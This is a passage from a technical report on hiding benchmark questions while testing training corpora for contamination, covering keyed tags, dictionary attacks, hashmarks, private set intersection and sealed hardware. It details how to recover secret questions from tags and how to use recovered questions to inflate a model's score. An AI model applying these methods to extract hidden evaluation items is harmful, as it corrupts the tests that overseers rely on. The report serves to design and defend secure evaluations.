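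*Dummy tags* hide how many windows there are. A dummy is a random string of the same length as a real tag, and nobody without the key can tell the two apart. If the tags must stay grouped by question, the owner can fill every group up to the same size. In the toy benchmark, 19 dummies would bring all five groups to nine tags each. In the running example, 100 tags per question would make 50,000 tags, or 800 kilobytes. A random 128-bit dummy has practically no chance of matching the corpus, so it can't hide which passages the lab recognizes as test material. To hide those passages, the owner would need decoys made from real text, such as old public exam questions that are probably in the corpus already. If the owner reuses the key, the dummies should stay the same too, or an observer could identify them as the tags that change.

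Using a new key for each release changes every tag, so an observer can no longer see which questions the owner kept, edited or dropped. The lab has to tag its corpus again each time, which is quick unless a slow key server computes the tags. If a page matches under both keys, the lab still learns that the leaked question is in both releases. A plain hash has no key to change, and adding a new public salt doesn't help against someone who knows the old questions, because they can hash them again.

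The lab can also delete duplicates and sort its tags by value, which destroys both the counts and the order. Databases often can't delete repeats, so *EncDBDB* (Fuhry, Jain and Kerschbaum, 2020) stores extra ciphertexts instead. For a column with 10,000 entries but only 256 different values, storing each value once takes 256 ciphertexts and reveals all the frequencies, while hiding them completely takes 10,000. A compromise that lets each ciphertext stand for at most nine entries takes about 2,000. But these ciphertexts are randomized, so comparing them directly wouldn't work, and the system needs a protected area inside the processor to search them.

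None of these measures stops an owner with the key from testing whether a particular page is in the corpus. Random dummies don't help, because they never equal the tag of a real page. The lab could add the tags of public pages that it never trained on, but then a match would no longer show that a page was in the training data. The lab is safer keeping its tags on its own machines, or making sure that nobody who receives them can compute new ones.

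## Recovering questions by dictionary attack

The contamination test cuts a text into windows, computes the tag of each one and looks for it in the owner's list. A match in a training corpus means that a question has leaked, but someone can also run the test on a file of guesses, where a match means that a guess was right. The computation is the same in both cases, so no hash or cipher can allow unlimited testing and prevent unlimited guessing. In the running example, anyone who has enough compute to tag the whole corpus can also test ten trillion guesses.

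Sometimes even the lab can't tell whether it is checking its training data or running a dictionary attack. Labs train partly on text written by other models, which can include millions of practice questions. A lab that honestly checks this text is also testing millions of guesses, and each match reveals the wording of a secret question.

A rate-limited key server can cap the number of guesses. Beyond that, the owner depends on how hard the questions are to guess.

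### Where the guesses come from

The public web is the easiest source of guesses. An attacker who has the owner's tags and can compute new ones only has to download a web crawl and run the test on it. This finds questions that someone has posted and any passage of 13 or more words that a question quotes from the web, such as part of an encyclopedia article.

An attacker who knows a quoted passage can use it to recover the question that follows. If the owner cut the passage and question into windows as one text, some window contains the last 12 words of the passage and the first word of the question. The attacker has to guess only that one word, and can then guess the rest of the question one word at a time in the same way. Nearly all of BoolQ's questions overlapped with Google's training data, so an attacker could recover most of the questions in a secret benchmark built the same way. The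 owner can prevent this by cutting the passage and the question separately, or by leaving the passage out.

Questions written from a template are almost as easy to recover. One example is the window "a train leaves Leeds at nine and travels north at 80 kilometres an". With 10,000 towns, 12 hours, four directions and 200 speeds, the template produces 96 million windows, which one processor core can tag in about ten seconds. An attacker may need only one published sample question to work out the template.

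Answers are often so short that an attacker can try every possibility. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If the owner lets the last window of a question extend into its answer, an attacker who has the question needs at most 1,000 guesses to find the answer. Leaving answers out of the tags is safer, though the test then can't show whether they leaked along with the questions.

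For ordinary prose, the attacker can give a language model the benchmark's subject and a few sample questions, and have it write millions of guesses in the same style. Very few will match a secret question in full, but 13 matching words are enough to start recovering it. The attacker can also combine methods, for instance by finding a source passage on the web and having the model write questions about it.

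### How hard a window is to guess

A language model gives any text a probability by predicting it one token at a time and multiplying the token probabilities. If a window has probability 1/2^*s*, its *surprisal* is *s* bits. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2^*s* texts can be at least as likely as that window, and an attacker who tries texts from most to least likely will reach it within 2^*s* guesses.

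Surprisal is also the number of bits the text takes up after a program compresses it using the model's predictions. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing. We can therefore use published compression results to estimate how hard text is to guess.

*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measured how well 80 open models compress text that first appeared around July 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. One of the best, Gemma-4-31B, reduced news to 7.46% of its original size, English fiction to 9.17% and mathematics papers to 5.98%. If the original text takes eight bits per character, the compressed news takes about 0.6. At these rates, a 65-character window, like the first one in the lighthouse question, takes 39 bits for news, 48 for fiction and 31 for mathematics.

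These figures are too low for an attacker who starts with no context, because the model had usually been given much of the same document before each prediction. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that the compressed size of scientific papers fell by about 0.43 percentage points each time the distance from the start of the document doubled. They left out the first kilobyte, where the model has little context. Extending their trend back to the first few words would add roughly three points, or 16 bits per window, giving about 47 bits for mathematics, 55 for news and 64 for fiction. An attacker who has read sample questions or found the source passage has some of the missing context. Normalization also helps the attacker slightly, because it removes the capitals and punctuation that the model had to predict.

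So 50 bits is a reasonable guess for a typical window, and testing that many candidates takes little computation. Tom's Hardware's *Tests show $30,000 AI GPUs are terrible password crackers* reports that an RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, computes 27.7 billion SHA-256 hashes of passwords a second. Nvidia's H200, a far more expensive chip for AI work, computes 15.1 billion. SHA-256 needs one inner step to hash a short password and two to hash a 65-character window, so the RTX 5090 could test about 14 billion windows a second.

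Writing the guesses is much slower than testing them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a speed of about 14,800 tokens a second for a large DeepSeek model on a server with eight GPUs. A 13-word window is about 17 tokens, so the server writes around 870 windows a second. The gaming card can test 16 million times as many.

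| Surprisal | Guesses | Testing them on one gaming card | Writing them on one eight-GPU server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 bits | 1 million | Under a millisecond | 20 minutes |
| 30 bits | 1 billion | 0.08 seconds | 14 days |
| 40 bits | 1 trillion | 80 seconds | 40 years |
| 50 bits | 1 quadrillion | 23 hours | 41,000 years |
| 60 bits | 1 quintillion | 2.6 years | 42 million years |

The last column gives the limit for guesses generated by a large model. The attacker can cut these figures about tenfold by generating whole questions, because a 60-word question contains 48 windows but takes only about as much work to generate as five separate windows. A lab has thousands of such servers, so 40 bits is within its reach if it cares enough, but 50 bits would take more computing than a benchmark could be worth. The column doesn't apply to guesses built from templates and word lists, because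 a program can produce those about as fast as the card can test them.

A smaller model generates text faster but predicts it less accurately. In Tan and colleagues' tests on news, a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters needed 56 bits for 65 characters where Gemma needed 39, which means more than 100,000 times as many guesses. The gap is smaller on predictable text. *Nacrith* (2026) reports that its compressor, built around a model of only 135 million parameters, reduced a British government report that postdates the model's training to 0.723 bits per character, or 47 bits per window. However, part of the compressor adapts to the document as it compresses it, which an attacker without the document can't reproduce.

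Cankaya and colleagues considered a similar problem. They propose giving an inspector hashes of everything that leaves an AI data centre, and they estimated how much text the inspector could recover by guessing. Assuming 1,000 plausible choices for each token and a chip as fast as the best Bitcoin miners, at 200 trillion hashes a second, the inspector could guess anything shorter than seven tokens within a month. They suggest hashing at least ten tokens at a time. By the same count, a 17-token window would take 10^51 guesses and be safe.

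That count is too optimistic about natural language because it treats the thousandth most likely word as just as good a guess as the first. A thousand equally likely choices amount to ten bits per token, while the estimate of 55 bits for a news window works out to about three bits per token. At that rate, ten tokens of ordinary prose would have only about 30 bits, and a model could search those possibilities in a week or two. Cankaya and colleagues do make generous assumptions about the attacker's hardware, but these matter much less than the order of the guesses.

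### The weakest windows

These figures are all averages, but the attacker can start with the windows that are easiest to guess, and the guarantee in Bellare and colleagues' Theorem 1 is limited by the easiest one.

Suppose the surprisals of the benchmark's 24,000 windows follow a bell curve with an average of 50 bits and a standard deviation of 10. The standard deviation is invented, since nobody seems to have measured it for exam questions. About 3,800 windows would then fall below 40 bits, 550 below 30 and 30 below 20. Neighbouring windows share most of their words, so the easily guessed ones come in clusters. If clusters typically have ten windows, the 550 below 30 bits lie in around 50 questions, or a tenth of the benchmark. According to the table, a single server could generate enough guesses to find most of them in two weeks.

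Instead of relying on such assumptions, an owner can run an open model on its own machines, compute the surprisal of every window and remove those with low surprisal before sending anything. It should give the model the same information an attacker would have, including any sample questions and public sources.

A leak can still make a window easier to guess than the owner's measurement suggests. A model that has memorized a leaked question can reproduce it, so the question's surprisal under that model is close to zero. The attacker may not know which of the texts the model reproduces are test questions, but could check them against the tags to find out.

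The other is progress in AI. OpenAI measures its models' loss, the average surprisal per token, on a fixed set of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated that this loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, and prose improved at the same rate, the surprisal of a 17-token window would fall by nearly four bits a year. An attacker would then need about a fourteenth as many guesses each year as the year before. Code may be a poor guide to prose, since it is easier to predict. Gemma, for example, compressed Python to 4.15% of its size. But tags that an owner published in 2026 will still be public in 2029, and a lab's unreleased models may already guess better than anything the owner can test with.

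### From one window to the whole question

With overlapping windows, an attacker who has one window can get the rest almost for free. Say the attacker has found this one, the eighth in the lighthouse question:

> oil on a winter night but only two litres on a summer night

The next window drops "oil" and adds one word at the end. The attacker tries every word in a 50,000-word vocabulary, and "the" produces a tag on the list. The following window starts with "a winter night", and the same search finds that its last word is "supply". The method also works backwards, by dropping the last word and trying each word in front of "oil". Recovering the other 47 windows takes at most 47 × 50,000 = 2.35 million guesses, which a single processor core can make in about a quarter of a second. A language model could put the most likely words first, but this is hardly necessary when the full search is so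 fast.

Shuffling the tags doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker doesn't need to know which tag comes next. The attacker checks each candidate against the whole list, and a match anywhere confirms the word. The order of the matches then shows the order of the words.

A rare name may be missing from the vocabulary, and the chain then stops until the attacker finds the name. The gaming card can try all 209 billion possible eight-letter names in 15 seconds. Removing a few windows from the list doesn't stop the chain for long either. With one window missing, the attacker has to guess two words at once, and trying all 2.5 billion pairs takes a fifth of a second. With two missing, trying all 125 trillion three-word combinations takes two and a half hours, or much less if a language model ranks them.

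So recovering a question with overlapping windows is roughly as hard as guessing its easiest window. At about 0.6 to 0.8 bits per character, a 60-word question has something like 200 bits of surprisal, far too many for any attacker to guess all at once. Windows let the attacker guess it in small steps and check each one.

### Sending fewer windows

The owner can remove the chain by sending only a few windows per question, far apart and hard to guess. For the lighthouse question, it might choose words 1 to 13, 24 to 36 and 48 to 60. This reduces the benchmark from 24,000 tags to 1,500. An attacker who finds one window still has to guess 13 new words to confirm the next. The words already found make this somewhat easier, but the attacker must still search through billions or trillions of guesses.

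The owner can also choose the three windows with the highest surprisal, as long as they don't overlap. This protects a question that contains one stock phrase, because the phrase is left off the list.

Fewer windows miss more partial copies, however.

| What the corpus contains | Matches out of 48 | Matches out of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word-for-word copy | 48 | 3 |
| "boat" changed to "ship" | 35 | 3 |
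| American spelling, "liters" | 22 | 1 |
| First two sentences only | 25 | 2 |
| First sentence only, with "A" changed to "The" | 7 | 0 |

The full list catches any copied run of 13 words, but these three windows can miss a run of 35 words, namely words 25 to 59. The owner also can no longer require 20 matching windows in a row, which was its best protection against false alarms. It could require two matches out of three instead, but would then miss the copy with American spelling.

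This is a good tradeoff for a benchmark that might leak as a whole file. If someone posted all 500 questions, the three windows would find nearly all of them. The tradeoff is worse for finding scattered quotations. An owner could start with the short list and send all 48 tags only for questions that produce a match, since those have probably leaked already.

### Hashmarks

The closest published design to deal with dictionary attacks on a benchmark is Bricman's hashmarks, in which the questions are public and the answers secret. The protocol has four steps:

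1. Each expert writes questions with answers, hashes the answers and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, without the hashes. The experts answer what they can, hash their answers in the same way and return them.
3. The auditor drops questions that too few experts answered and questions on which the hashes disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions with their hashed answers. Developers hash their model's answers and compare.

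The auditor can check that the experts agree without seeing their answers. But a small difference in wording changes the whole hash, so each question needs one exact answer. That answer must also be hard to guess. Bricman suggests using the standard name of a chemical, or its structure in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of letters and symbols.

Two defences make guessing harder. Each question serves as the salt for its answer, so attackers cannot use precomputed lists of hashed answers, known as rainbow tables. The answers are also hashed with a slow function, argon2id, set to 128 rounds and 100 megabytes of memory. According to Bricman, one core of an ordinary processor then computes about one hash a minute. At that speed, hashing a list of a million chemical names would take one core almost two years. The memory requirement makes it hard to run many guesses in parallel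 on specialized chips.

Language models weaken this protection. A model that rarely gets the answer right the first time may still get it within a hundred tries, which take 100 minutes. Bricman calls this *likelihood prioritization* and concedes that slow hashing and salting are the protocol's only defences against it. He argues that a model which needs only a hundred tries already has part of the knowledge, so the attacker gains less than it seems. This is a fair point about an AI model's abilities, but it does little to reassure someone trying to keep the answers secret.

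Bricman also considers revealing only how many answers are correct. An attacker could then change one answer and run the check again. If the total went down, the old answer was right.

### Why these defences don't carry over

Slow hashing burdens an honest lab more than most attackers, because the lab has ten trillion windows to tag. If each hash took one core a minute, tagging them all would take 19 million core-years.

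A lab could use a milder slowdown such as bcrypt, an older slow hash that an H200 computes 275,300 times a second in the password tests in Tom's Hardware. A thousand of these chips would hash ten trillion windows in about ten hours. An outsider with one gaming card would need 42 days to test a trillion guesses, instead of 80 seconds. But bcrypt would only slow down guesses that are quick to generate, such as those from templates and word lists. It wouldn't slow down a server that writes 870 windows a second, because the hash runs at about 300,000 a second. Following the chain from one window to the next would still take only about eight seconds. A lab that can tag its corpus overnight could also test ten trillion guesses in another night.

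Salts work a little better than slow hashing. In a hashmark, the developer knows which question the model is answering, and so which salt to use. A lab doesn't know which question a window of its corpus might match, so if each question has its own salt, the lab has to tag the whole corpus 500 times. With a fast hash, this increases the work from 12 core-days to about 16 core-years, which a large lab could manage, but at one hash a minute it would take 9.5 billion core-years.

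Giving each question its own salt makes more work for the lab, but each guess then tests one question instead of all 500. This adds about nine bits to the attacker's work, which could make some easily guessed windows hard to recover. It doesn't help against an attacker who has already found one window of a question, because the match also shows which salt to use for the rest. Sending fewer windows protects the questions better and makes no extra work for the lab.

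### What a recovered question is worth

The most direct use of recovered questions is to raise a model's score. Suppose a model can answer 40% of a benchmark's 500 questions, and the lab recovers 50 of them and trains the model until it memorizes the answers. The model then gets those 50 right and 40% of the other 450, for a total of 230 out of 500, or 46%. Chance alone would usually move a score on 500 questions by only about two points, so a gain of six could easily change a ranking.

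The lab would also need the answers, but it could pay experts to solve 50 questions. It could then train on practice material on the same subjects instead of the questions themselves. This could help with the rest of the benchmark too, and a later check would find no exact match.

For a benchmark about dangerous abilities, the questions may matter more than the score. A question about one step in making a pathogen reveals that experts consider that step important, even to someone who found the question by testing a list of a million guesses. Bricman worries about this even for hashmarks, where the questions are public by design, and cites a 2004 report that a terrorist group turned to biological weapons only after its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make.

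Bricman proposes adding harmless questions as false leads, but they also make the score less informative. If only 10% of the questions concern real dangers, a model could score 90% while getting all the dangerous ones wrong. Hiding the questions would be hard in a hashmark, because the model has to read them. A secret benchmark does hide its questions, but a dictionary attack can recover them.

The owner may never find out that questions have been recovered. An attacker with the tags and a way to compute new ones can work on a private machine, leaving no record, and has no reason to publish the results. If someone steals the tags and the key, the owner can estimate the damage by running the same attack with the best models and crawls it can get, but a better-equipped attacker may have recovered more. If companies use the benchmark to decide whether a model is safe to release, the prudent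 choice would be to retire all 500 questions and write new ones.

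## Methods that reveal less: blinded tags, private set intersection and sealed hardware

A dictionary attack is easiest for someone who can compute tags without anyone counting the guesses. The owner or an auditor can prevent unsupervised guessing by keeping the key and making the lab request every tag, but then the lab has to show its text to the key holder. Cryptographic methods and sealed hardware offer two ways to avoid that disclosure.

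### Computing a tag without seeing the text

*Oblivious tag computation* lets a key holder compute the tag of a window it can't read. The usual construction works in a *group*, a set of numbers that the parties multiply using remainder arithmetic. Raising a number *h* to a secret power *k* is quick, but in a large enough group nobody knows a practical way to find *k* from *h* and *h*^*k*.

Let H(*x*) be a hash that turns the window *x* into a member of the group. The tag of *x* is H(*x*)^*k*, where *k* is the secret key. The lab gets it in three steps:

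1. The lab picks a random number *r* and sends H(*x*)^*r* to the key holder.
2. The key holder raises this to the power *k* and returns H(*x*)^(*rk*).
3. The lab raises the result to the power 1/*r*, which removes *r* and leaves H(*x*)^*k*.

The order of the exponents makes no difference, so the lab can remove *r* after the key holder has applied *k*, without ever seeing *k*. The key holder sees only H(*x*)^*r*, which is equally likely to be almost any member of the group, whatever text the window contains.

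A toy example uses the group of 11 non-zero remainders that square numbers leave when divided by 23: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12, 13, 16 and 18. In this example, *k* = 3 and the lab wants tags for two three-word windows.

| Window | H(*x*) | *r* | Lab sends | Key holder returns | Lab raises it to | Tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "supply boat leaves" | 3 | 2 | 9 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| "the harbour lights" | 6 | 3 | 9 | 16 | 4 | 9 |

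The key holder receives 9 and returns 16 for both windows, yet the lab ends up with different tags. The key holder therefore cannot tell which window a 9 came from. The lab needs a new *r* for each window, because with a fixed *r*, equal windows would produce equal requests, and the key holder could see which windows in the corpus match.

The tag is still deterministic. If the lab asks about "supply boat leaves" again with *r* = 5, it sends 13 and receives 12, but the tag is again 4. Anyone who holds a list of such tags can still see repeats and look for matches. But the lab now has to send a request to test a guess, and the key holder can count and refuse requests. An auditor who holds the key still shouldn't receive the owner's tags.

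In *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) use this construction in an elliptic-curve group with a 224-bit key. They argue that the tags of some texts reveal nothing about the tags of others if the hash behaves like a random oracle, a standard assumption about such groups holds, and both sides follow the protocol.

### Private set intersection

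In *private set intersection*, two parties learn which items their sets share, or how many, and nothing else about each other's sets. Blinded tags are enough to do this. In the toy example, suppose the benchmark owner holds the key and has three windows, which hash to 2, 3 and 4 and have the tags 8, 4 and 18. The owner sends the lab the list 4, 8, 18. The lab has obtained the tags 4 and 9, so it learns that "supply boat leaves" is in the benchmark. It also learns that the benchmark has two other windows, but it can't test guesses about them without the owner's help. The owner learns only that the lab made two requests.

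This would take a lot of computation and data transfer for a real corpus, because the lab would need ten trillion blinded tags, each requiring three exponentiations. If a core can do 10,000 exponentiations a second, that is about 95 core-years, compared with 12 core-days for a keyed hash. At the 29 bytes per value that Thomas and colleagues report, the two sides would also exchange 290 terabytes in each direction.

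Swapping the roles, as with the keyed filter, is much more efficient. The lab holds the key, and the owner asks for only 24,000 blinded tags, which take about 700 kilobytes each way. The owner looks them up in the lab's list of corpus tags to see which windows match, while the lab sees nothing.

A small change reduces the output to a count. The owner blinds all its windows with the same *r*, and the lab shuffles its answers before returning them. The owner can then remove *r* and count the matches, but can't tell which windows matched. If the lab shuffles only within each question, the owner gets one count per question.

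Messaging apps also have to match a short list against a very long one when they check a phone's address book for existing users. Hetz, Schneider and Weinert (2023), in *Scaling Mobile Private Contact Discovery to Billions of Users*, compared methods for checking 1,024 contacts against about 2.1 billion users, which they believed was the first attempt at more than a billion. The lab's list would be about 4,700 times longer than that list of users, so the last column below is a rough extrapolation.

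| Method | 1,024 contacts, 2.1 billion users | 24,000 windows, ten trillion corpus windows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The server computes on encrypted queries | Under 80 MiB of traffic, over 35 seconds on 24 threads | At least 44 days on 24 threads, up to 9 TB of traffic |
| The client downloads a filter of keyed tags | 8 GiB download | 40 TB download, then about a minute of queries |
| The client queries two separate servers | Under 2 seconds, with up to 32 times less setup data than the filter | About 1.3 TB of setup data, if the saving stays the same |

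The first method uses *homomorphic encryption*, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It is slow because the server must process its whole database for each client. A lab could split the job across 100 machines and finish in about half a day.

The filter needs only four bytes per user because the program compares each tag with the few tags stored in two possible places, instead of with the whole list. The lab could also avoid most of its work by using an ordinary cipher such as AES as the keyed function, because it can run the cipher on its own corpus at full speed. Only the owner's 24,000 windows then need the slow joint computation, in which the two sides evaluate the cipher together without showing each other the key or the text. The tagging would take days of computing instead of decades. If the lab listed only non-overlapping 13-word tiles, the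 download would shrink to about 3 terabytes.

Hetz and colleagues' own method avoids the download with *private information retrieval*, which lets someone fetch an entry from a list without revealing which one. The method uses two servers. For a benchmark, the lab could run one and an auditor the other. Beforehand, the first server sends the owner many random sets of positions in the list, each with a checksum of the entries in that set. To read entry 8, the owner finds a set that contains it, say 3, 8 and 12, and requests the checksum of entries 3 and 12 from the second server. Subtracting that checksum from the one for the full set gives entry 8, which the owner never requested from the second server. The lookup is no longer private if the two servers share their records.

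### Checking for stolen passwords

Google has used blinded tags on a large scale to warn people whose passwords have been stolen. Thomas and colleagues collected over 4 billion stolen pairs of usernames and passwords and wrote an extension for the Chrome browser that checks each login against them:

1. The server computes a slow hash of every stolen pair, raises it to a secret power and sorts the results into 65,536 groups by the first two bytes of the hash.
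2. When someone logs in to a website, the extension hashes the username and password in the same way. It sends the first two bytes, along with the hash raised to a secret power of its own.
3. The server adds its own power and returns the result with the whole matching group.
4. The extension removes its power and looks for the result in the group.

The answer stays hidden from the server. Over about a month in early 2019, nearly 670,000 people used the extension for more than 21 million logins. The extension found that 1.5% of those logins used stolen credentials, and 26% of its warnings led the user to choose a new password.

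The extension deliberately reveals the two bytes because it would otherwise have to download the entire database. Thomas and colleagues estimated that 357,000 to 476,000 username-password pairs worldwide share any given prefix. This protects someone the server knows nothing about, but it gives less protection to someone whose username the server knows. At 0.7 seconds per hash, a dishonest server could hash that username with each of a million popular passwords in about eight core-days, and only about 15 of the results would match the prefix. The team planned to switch to a prefix that depends only on the username, which reveals nothing about the password but doubles the hashing time. *Protocols for checking compromised credentials* (Li, Pal and colleagues, 2019) gave the first formal description of such services and the threats they face.

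The same shortcut would work badly for a benchmark. The owner's 24,000 windows would fall into nearly a third of the 65,536 groups, so the owner would still have to download nearly a third of the list. The prefixes would also expose the questions, as short tags do. A wrong window has about a 31% chance of matching a prefix the owner sent, but the chance that all 48 windows of a wrong 60-word question match is less than 1 in 10^24. The lab could therefore confirm a guess at a whole question almost as reliably as with a list of plain hashes, and its guessing would not be slowed by the slow hash that protects the passwords.

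### What the output gives away

Even a perfect protocol reveals its output. Suppose a check reports only the number of matching windows, which is 312. The lab adds one guessed window to its corpus and runs the check again. If the number is now 313, the guess is in the benchmark. The benchmark owner could likewise add a sentence from a novel to the benchmark to test whether the corpus contains it.

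Someone with many guesses can test several at once. *Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) illustrates an attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2022. In the example, the attacker has six guesses, numbered 1 to 6, and the other side's set contains 1 and 2.

1. The attacker submits all six guesses, and the count is 2.
2. The attacker submits 1, 2 and 3. The count is again 2, so 4, 5 and 6 must all be wrong.
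3. The attacker submits 1 and 2. The count is still 2, so both are right and 3 is wrong.

An attacker with six guesses, one of them right, can find the right one in three runs. A million guesses take about 20 runs, because each run halves the candidates. Proofs that the protocol is secure don't rule out this attack, because the attacker follows the protocol exactly and only chooses what to submit.

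Background knowledge makes the search faster. *Birds of a Feather Leak Together* (Tiwari, 2024) summarizes Guo and colleagues' simulation of an attack on a COVID-19 contact-tracing app, in which the attacker grouped people by symptoms so that those likely to be infected were tested together. On average, 135 runs identified 25.9 infected patients' tokens. A lab could similarly group its guesses by the probability a language model assigns them. Limiting the number of runs gave only partial protection. In a simulation of a Facebook advertising tool that allowed one run a day, 30 runs found between four and eight members of the secret set.

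Reporting a different total doesn't solve the problem. If the check reveals how many different windows the two sides have between them, the attacker can calculate the number they share:

shared = lab's windows + owner's windows − windows in the combined set.

Raguso and colleagues show that an attacker who doesn't know the size of the other set can work it out with only three extra runs. Requiring large inputs doesn't help either, because the attacks don't depend on the sets being small or unusual.

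Some protocols leak more than their intended output. Raguso and colleagues also attacked a Meta protocol that matches customer records held by two companies. To save computation, the protocol gives one company coded copies of both tables, in which equal values have equal codes. The attacker puts all its guesses into one long record. Because the protocol keeps the order of values within that record, the attacker can match each code to its guess and look for those codes in the other company's records. A single run reveals every correct guess and which ones occur together. A benchmark check that returned coded windows grouped by question would have the same weakness.

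The owner's best defence is to allow very few runs, since an honest check needs only about one per corpus. Adding random noise to the total also helps. Noise that shifts the total by ten on average would hide a single guessed window, while a leak of the entire benchmark would still add 24,000. But a correct guess at a whole question adds 48, which would usually be visible, and an attacker who could repeat the run a few hundred times could average the noise away.

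### Comparing the texts inside sealed hardware

A *trusted execution environment* runs a program on data that the machine's operator can't read. An ordinary program inside it can compare readable text, so the check needs no tags.

According to Trask and colleagues, the hardware manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so anyone can check that a signature comes from a genuine chip. Each time the protected environment starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the environment keeps in memory, so an operator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext.

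The two sides also need to know which program is running. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the proof, called *remote attestation*, as

σ = Sign(*sk*, Hash(code), nonce),

where *sk* is the chip's signing key and the nonce is a random number chosen by whoever asks. The nonce shows that the chip signed the statement just now and that nobody is replaying an old one. The hash identifies the program, but only to someone who knows what hash to expect. Trask and colleagues therefore recommend *reproducible builds*, which let anyone compile the published source code and get exactly the same program, with the same hash.

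A contamination check could work like this:

1. The owner and the lab agree on an open-source program that cuts text into windows, looks for matches and outputs one number.
2. Someone starts the program on a sealed machine, and each side checks the attestation for itself.
3. The owner sends the 500 questions, encrypted so that only the program can read them.
4. The lab streams in its corpus, also encrypted. The program searches each page and discards it.
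5. The program releases the number of leaked questions, deletes the questions and shuts down.

*Language model developers should report train-test overlap* describes a protocol in which a developer and an outside party publish similar statistics while the training data stays private. Sealed hardware would let them keep the test secret as well.

One machine running at the speed of the decon search tool would need about four days to read 60 terabytes. Trask and colleagues cite an Nvidia estimate of less than 5% overhead for confidential computing on its H100 chip. If the overhead were similar for a text search, sealing the machine would add about five hours. The program could also apply better rules than simply counting matching tags, such as reporting a question only if 20 consecutive windows occur in one document. But the lab can still put guesses in its corpus and learn from the result whether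 they were right.

### Matching by meaning

Sealed hardware could also help with paraphrases, which exact tags miss. Some set-intersection protocols tolerate misspellings or inconsistent formatting, but Duddu and He note that these can't match records by meaning. They propose running a language model inside sealed hardware and giving it every party's private data. In one example, three parties hold lists of prescribed drugs with no drug in common. The first lists warfarin and aspirin, the second clopidogrel and naproxen, and the third heparin and diclofenac. When asked which classes of drugs with a bleeding risk all three prescribe, the model should answer "Anticoagulants and NSAIDs" without revealing who prescribes what.

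According to results that Duddu and He cite, running a language model with cryptography alone would take hundreds of seconds per token. Sealed hardware blocks the operator's access, but the model may still repeat private text in its answers. Duddu and He train the model to resist this and add a monitor that rewrites suspicious answers. These measures lowered performance on other tasks by less than six percentage points.

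They did not test the method on contamination. For a benchmark check, the program could search for near-copies, as Spiesberger and colleagues did in the open with Olmo 3. The model would judge only the pages that embeddings pick out. The program could output just the number of questions with a paraphrase in the corpus, which leaves the model little room to leak text. But preparing embeddings for ten trillion words would take far more computation than looking for exact matches.

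### Hidden questions in practice

So far, sealed hardware has mainly helped benchmark owners to test models without revealing the questions, rather than to search training data.

*TRUCE*, a 2024 system from Microsoft Research India, compared ordinary hardware, sealed hardware and a purely cryptographic protocol. The table shows the time per test item for two language models.

| Model | Ordinary hardware | Sealed hardware | Cryptography alone |
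| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-Base | 0.00137 s | 0.00161 s | 1.322 s |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.05298 s | 0.05354 s | 12.269 s |

For Llama 2, sealing the hardware added about 1% to the running time, while the cryptographic protocol was 232 times slower. The protocol also needed about 199 terabytes of communication for 5,153 test items, compared with 26 gigabytes for the sealed hardware. It didn't require either side to trust a chip maker, but it assumed that both would run the agreed code. It kept the model's weights secret but not its architecture.

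Two years later, Isaac and colleagues announced a pilot with a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested the model on prompts from the AI benchmarking consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied the coordinating software, PySyft. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute, had used only the old model GPT-2 and five rows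 of a biology dataset, both public.

The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 with an Intel processor, in Google's cloud. Each side had to approve the other's code, but some of Google's code was secret. The plan was to let a party hide code only if it called nothing except approved functions that can't send data out. Making Google's model fit that plan would have taken a lot of extra engineering, so AVERI accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect. Trask and colleagues list two more weaknesses. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the operating system builds, which require private signing keys, and Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

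The usual argument for sealed hardware is that the cloud provider and the chip maker are unlikely to collude against a customer. In the pilot, however, the cloud provider was also the company that the prompts had to be hidden from. A contamination check could avoid most of these problems. Its program is a simple text search that both sides can read in full, and it can run in the cloud of a company that has no stake in the result. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, and a short public program would be easier to review.

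In *P4Bench* (2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues publish the problems and keep only the answers private. They use *zero-knowledge proofs*, which convince anyone that a statement is true without revealing why. The company that runs the model proves that the model's answer is correct, and the public can check the proof without learning the answer. They tried this on two kinds of mathematical problem, including Boolean satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that make a long formula true. A program can check these answers directly, so the benchmark's owner doesn't have to publish hashes of them, which Bricman's hashmarks require. The method wouldn't work for an essay question, and it doesn't test whether a secret question is in a training corpus.

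### Attacks on sealed hardware

Thomas and colleagues decided against sealed hardware in 2019 because researchers had already extracted secrets from such chips through *side channels*, such as timing and patterns of memory use. The messaging app Signal uses it to match address books, but Hetz and colleagues warn that even a program without bugs can be open to attack. Duddu and He exclude side channels from their security claims.

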